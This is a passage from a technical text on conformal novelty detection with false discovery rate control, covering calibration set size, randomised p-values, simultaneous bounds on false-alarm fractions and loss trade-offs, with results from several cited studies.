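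A slightly larger calibration set can give worse results. With 1,100 calibration inputs, the figure for five novel inputs falls from 3.1% to 2.4%, because the procedure still needs ten small p-values and known inputs are less likely to produce the rest. The figure jumps from 33% to 100% when the calibration set grows from 1,998 to 1,999 inputs, because the procedure can then flag just five inputs.

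Since the batch contains πm novel inputs, a perfect score is guaranteed to flag them only if n + 1 is at least 1/(απ), whatever the batch size. For α = 10%, this requires at least 999 calibration inputs if 1% of the batch is novel, and 9,999 if 0.1% is. The procedure doesn't use the share of novel inputs, but a designer needs a rough estimate of it to know whether the calibration set is large enough.

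In a large batch, the procedure flags inputs with p-values up to t only if novel inputs are at least 1 + (1/α − 1)/π times as likely as known ones to have p-values that low, where π is the share of novel inputs. For α = 10%, this factor is 31 when π is 30% and 901 when π is 1%. A rule that flags 70% of novel inputs and 5% of known ones has a factor of only 14, which is too low in both cases.

The usual ranking measure, which averages over all thresholds, can therefore be very misleading. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores that both ranked a random novel input above a random known one 90% of the time. They used 1,000 calibration inputs, and each batch had 1,000 inputs, 5% of them novel. The procedure flagged 49.5% of the novel inputs with one score and 0.02% with the other. The better score gave many more novel inputs extremely small p-values.

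They found the same pattern on eight public data sets with three novelty detectors. Each batch had 95 known and 5 novel inputs, and α was 10%. The table shows four of the data sets, each with the detector that scored best on the ranking measure.

| Data set | Ranking measure | Novel inputs scoring above 99.5% of known ones | Flagged, 100 calibration inputs | Flagged, 250 | Flagged, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
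| Shuttle | 99.8% | 98% | 0.8% | 72% | 96% |
| PageBlocks | 97.1% | 36% | 0.4% | 10% | 25% |
| Pendigits | 97.0% | 21% | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| Satellite | 86.7% | 42% | 0% | 10% | 34% |

With 100 calibration inputs, even a perfect detector would flag only 2.6% of novel inputs on average, so a better detector could not have helped. With 2,000, the detector was the main limit on the fraction flagged. Across all 24 combinations, doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 changed that fraction by at most 3.3 percentage points, while changing the detector on PageBlocks raised it from 3% to 25%. Checking the third column requires labelled novel inputs, which a designer rarely has before deployment.

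Whether the system flags an input also depends on the rest of the batch. In another test, the researchers kept one novel input and its p-value fixed and added known inputs around it. Across the data sets, the system flagged the novel input a median of 22% to 33% of the time in a batch of 10, depending on the detector, and 4% to 9% of the time in a batch of 100. A hospital that ran the procedure daily could flag a scan on a quiet day that it would have accepted on a busy one. The designer should define the batches before looking at the p-values, since choosing them afterwards would undermine the guarantee.

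Random numbers can remove the lower limit on p-values. If j calibration inputs score higher than the new input, and there are no ties, the randomised p-value is (j + U)/(n + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, proved that the false discovery rate stays at or below (1 − π)α if each input gets its own independent U. Giving the smallest random numbers to the inputs with the highest scores breaks this guarantee. In a simulation with 19 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and a limit of 5%, doing so raised the false discovery rate to between 31% and 36%.

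Randomising adds no information about the known inputs, so it can't generally replace a larger calibration set. In one of Deng and Fu's examples, with a fixed threshold of 5%, randomising raised the fraction of novel inputs flagged from 37% to 42% with 50 calibration inputs but made almost no difference with 500. Randomising can also lead to different decisions for two identical scans.

### Bounds for the batch in hand

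The limit on the false discovery rate, like the limit on wrongful rejection, holds only on average, here over both calibration sets and batches. In Hennhöfer and Preisach's tests with 2,000 calibration inputs, the average fraction of false alarms exceeded the 10% limit for a median of 37% of calibration sets. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues, which are valid for most calibration sets, reduced that share to at most 5%. But the median fraction of novel inputs flagged fell from 10.3% to 0.7%, so this protection is practical only when the score separates novel inputs from the rest almost perfectly.

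The guarantee also fails if the designer raises α after seeing how few inputs the system flags. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) solve both problems in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* with an upper bound on the actual fraction of false alarms. The bound holds at every threshold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Their method simulates the p-values of known inputs, which have the same joint distribution whatever the data because they depend only on ranks. Each simulation draws n + m random numbers and ranks the last m among the first n. Repeating this many times gives a curve that limits how many known inputs have p-values of t or less, at all thresholds t simultaneously. If the curve's limit is 25 known inputs at some threshold and the system flags 100 inputs there, at most 25% of the flags are false alarms.

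Two refinements tighten the bound. First, raising the threshold to flag ten more inputs can add at most ten false alarms, so a good bound at a low threshold also limits false alarms at higher ones. Second, the large p-values give an upper limit on the number of known inputs in the batch, much as Storey's estimate does. An earlier method in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) uses a straight line instead of a simulated curve, so its bound is loose for the small p-values that matter most.

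Song and colleagues tested the bound on simulated batches of 1,000 inputs, 10% of them novel. They set it to hold at every threshold with 90% probability, and it did so in 96 of 100 runs. In a drug-screening experiment, where a selected compound was a false discovery if it did not bind strongly enough to its target, the bound held in 92 of 100 runs. When they instead raised α in steps of 5 points until the system selected at least 5% of the compounds, the fraction of false discoveries was often higher than the final α. The bound is more cautious than necessary for a designer who will use only one threshold.

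### Flags on misclassified known inputs

All of these methods count every flagged known input as a false alarm, even one that the classifier would have mislabelled, which a combined rejector is meant to flag. In the earlier example with 1,000 known inputs, calibrating on all of them led the system to reject 20 that the classifier labelled correctly and 30 that it mislabelled. If the batch also contains ten novel inputs and the system flags seven of them, false alarms make up 50 of the 57 flags (88%) when only novel inputs count as correct flags, but 20 of the 57 (35%) when mislabelled inputs count too.

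To limit the fraction of flagged inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly, the designer can calibrate only on correctly classified known inputs. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then limits the expected value of this fraction to α times the proportion of correctly classified inputs in the batch. More inputs are now worth flagging, so the minimum number of flags is easier to reach, but only if some of these inputs have extremely high scores. An ambiguous input from a familiar class may not score high enough.

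A designer could also use the drug-screening method to select inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because the method defines a false discovery by a label that nobody has seen yet. However, its guarantee assumes that the whole batch, including the labels, is exchangeable with the calibration data, so without changes it does not cover a batch with novel inputs.

### Missed novel inputs

A system that flags nothing has a false discovery rate of zero and accepts every novel input. Even when the procedure works well, it limits wasted reviews but not the harm from accepted inputs. In the t^0.12 example with a novel share of 30%, 7% of flags are false alarms, but the system misses 37% of novel inputs, which make up 14% of everything it accepts.

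A 10% limit on false alarms can also be far too strict given the losses. With the losses used earlier (0.2 for rejecting a known input and 1 for accepting a novel one) and a classifier that labels known inputs almost perfectly, rejecting an input has the lower expected loss whenever its chance of being novel is more than one in six. When 10% of inputs are novel, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold gives an average loss of 0.047 per input. The threshold with the lowest average loss gives 0.039, and 37.5% of its flags are false alarms.

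On this curve, the threshold with the lowest loss has a false discovery rate of 37.5% whatever the share of novel inputs. A designer who knew the curve could therefore set α to 37.5%, use Storey's correction and come close to the lowest loss without knowing the share. Curves of other shapes generally lack this property, and finding the curve requires examples of the novel inputs that will arrive.
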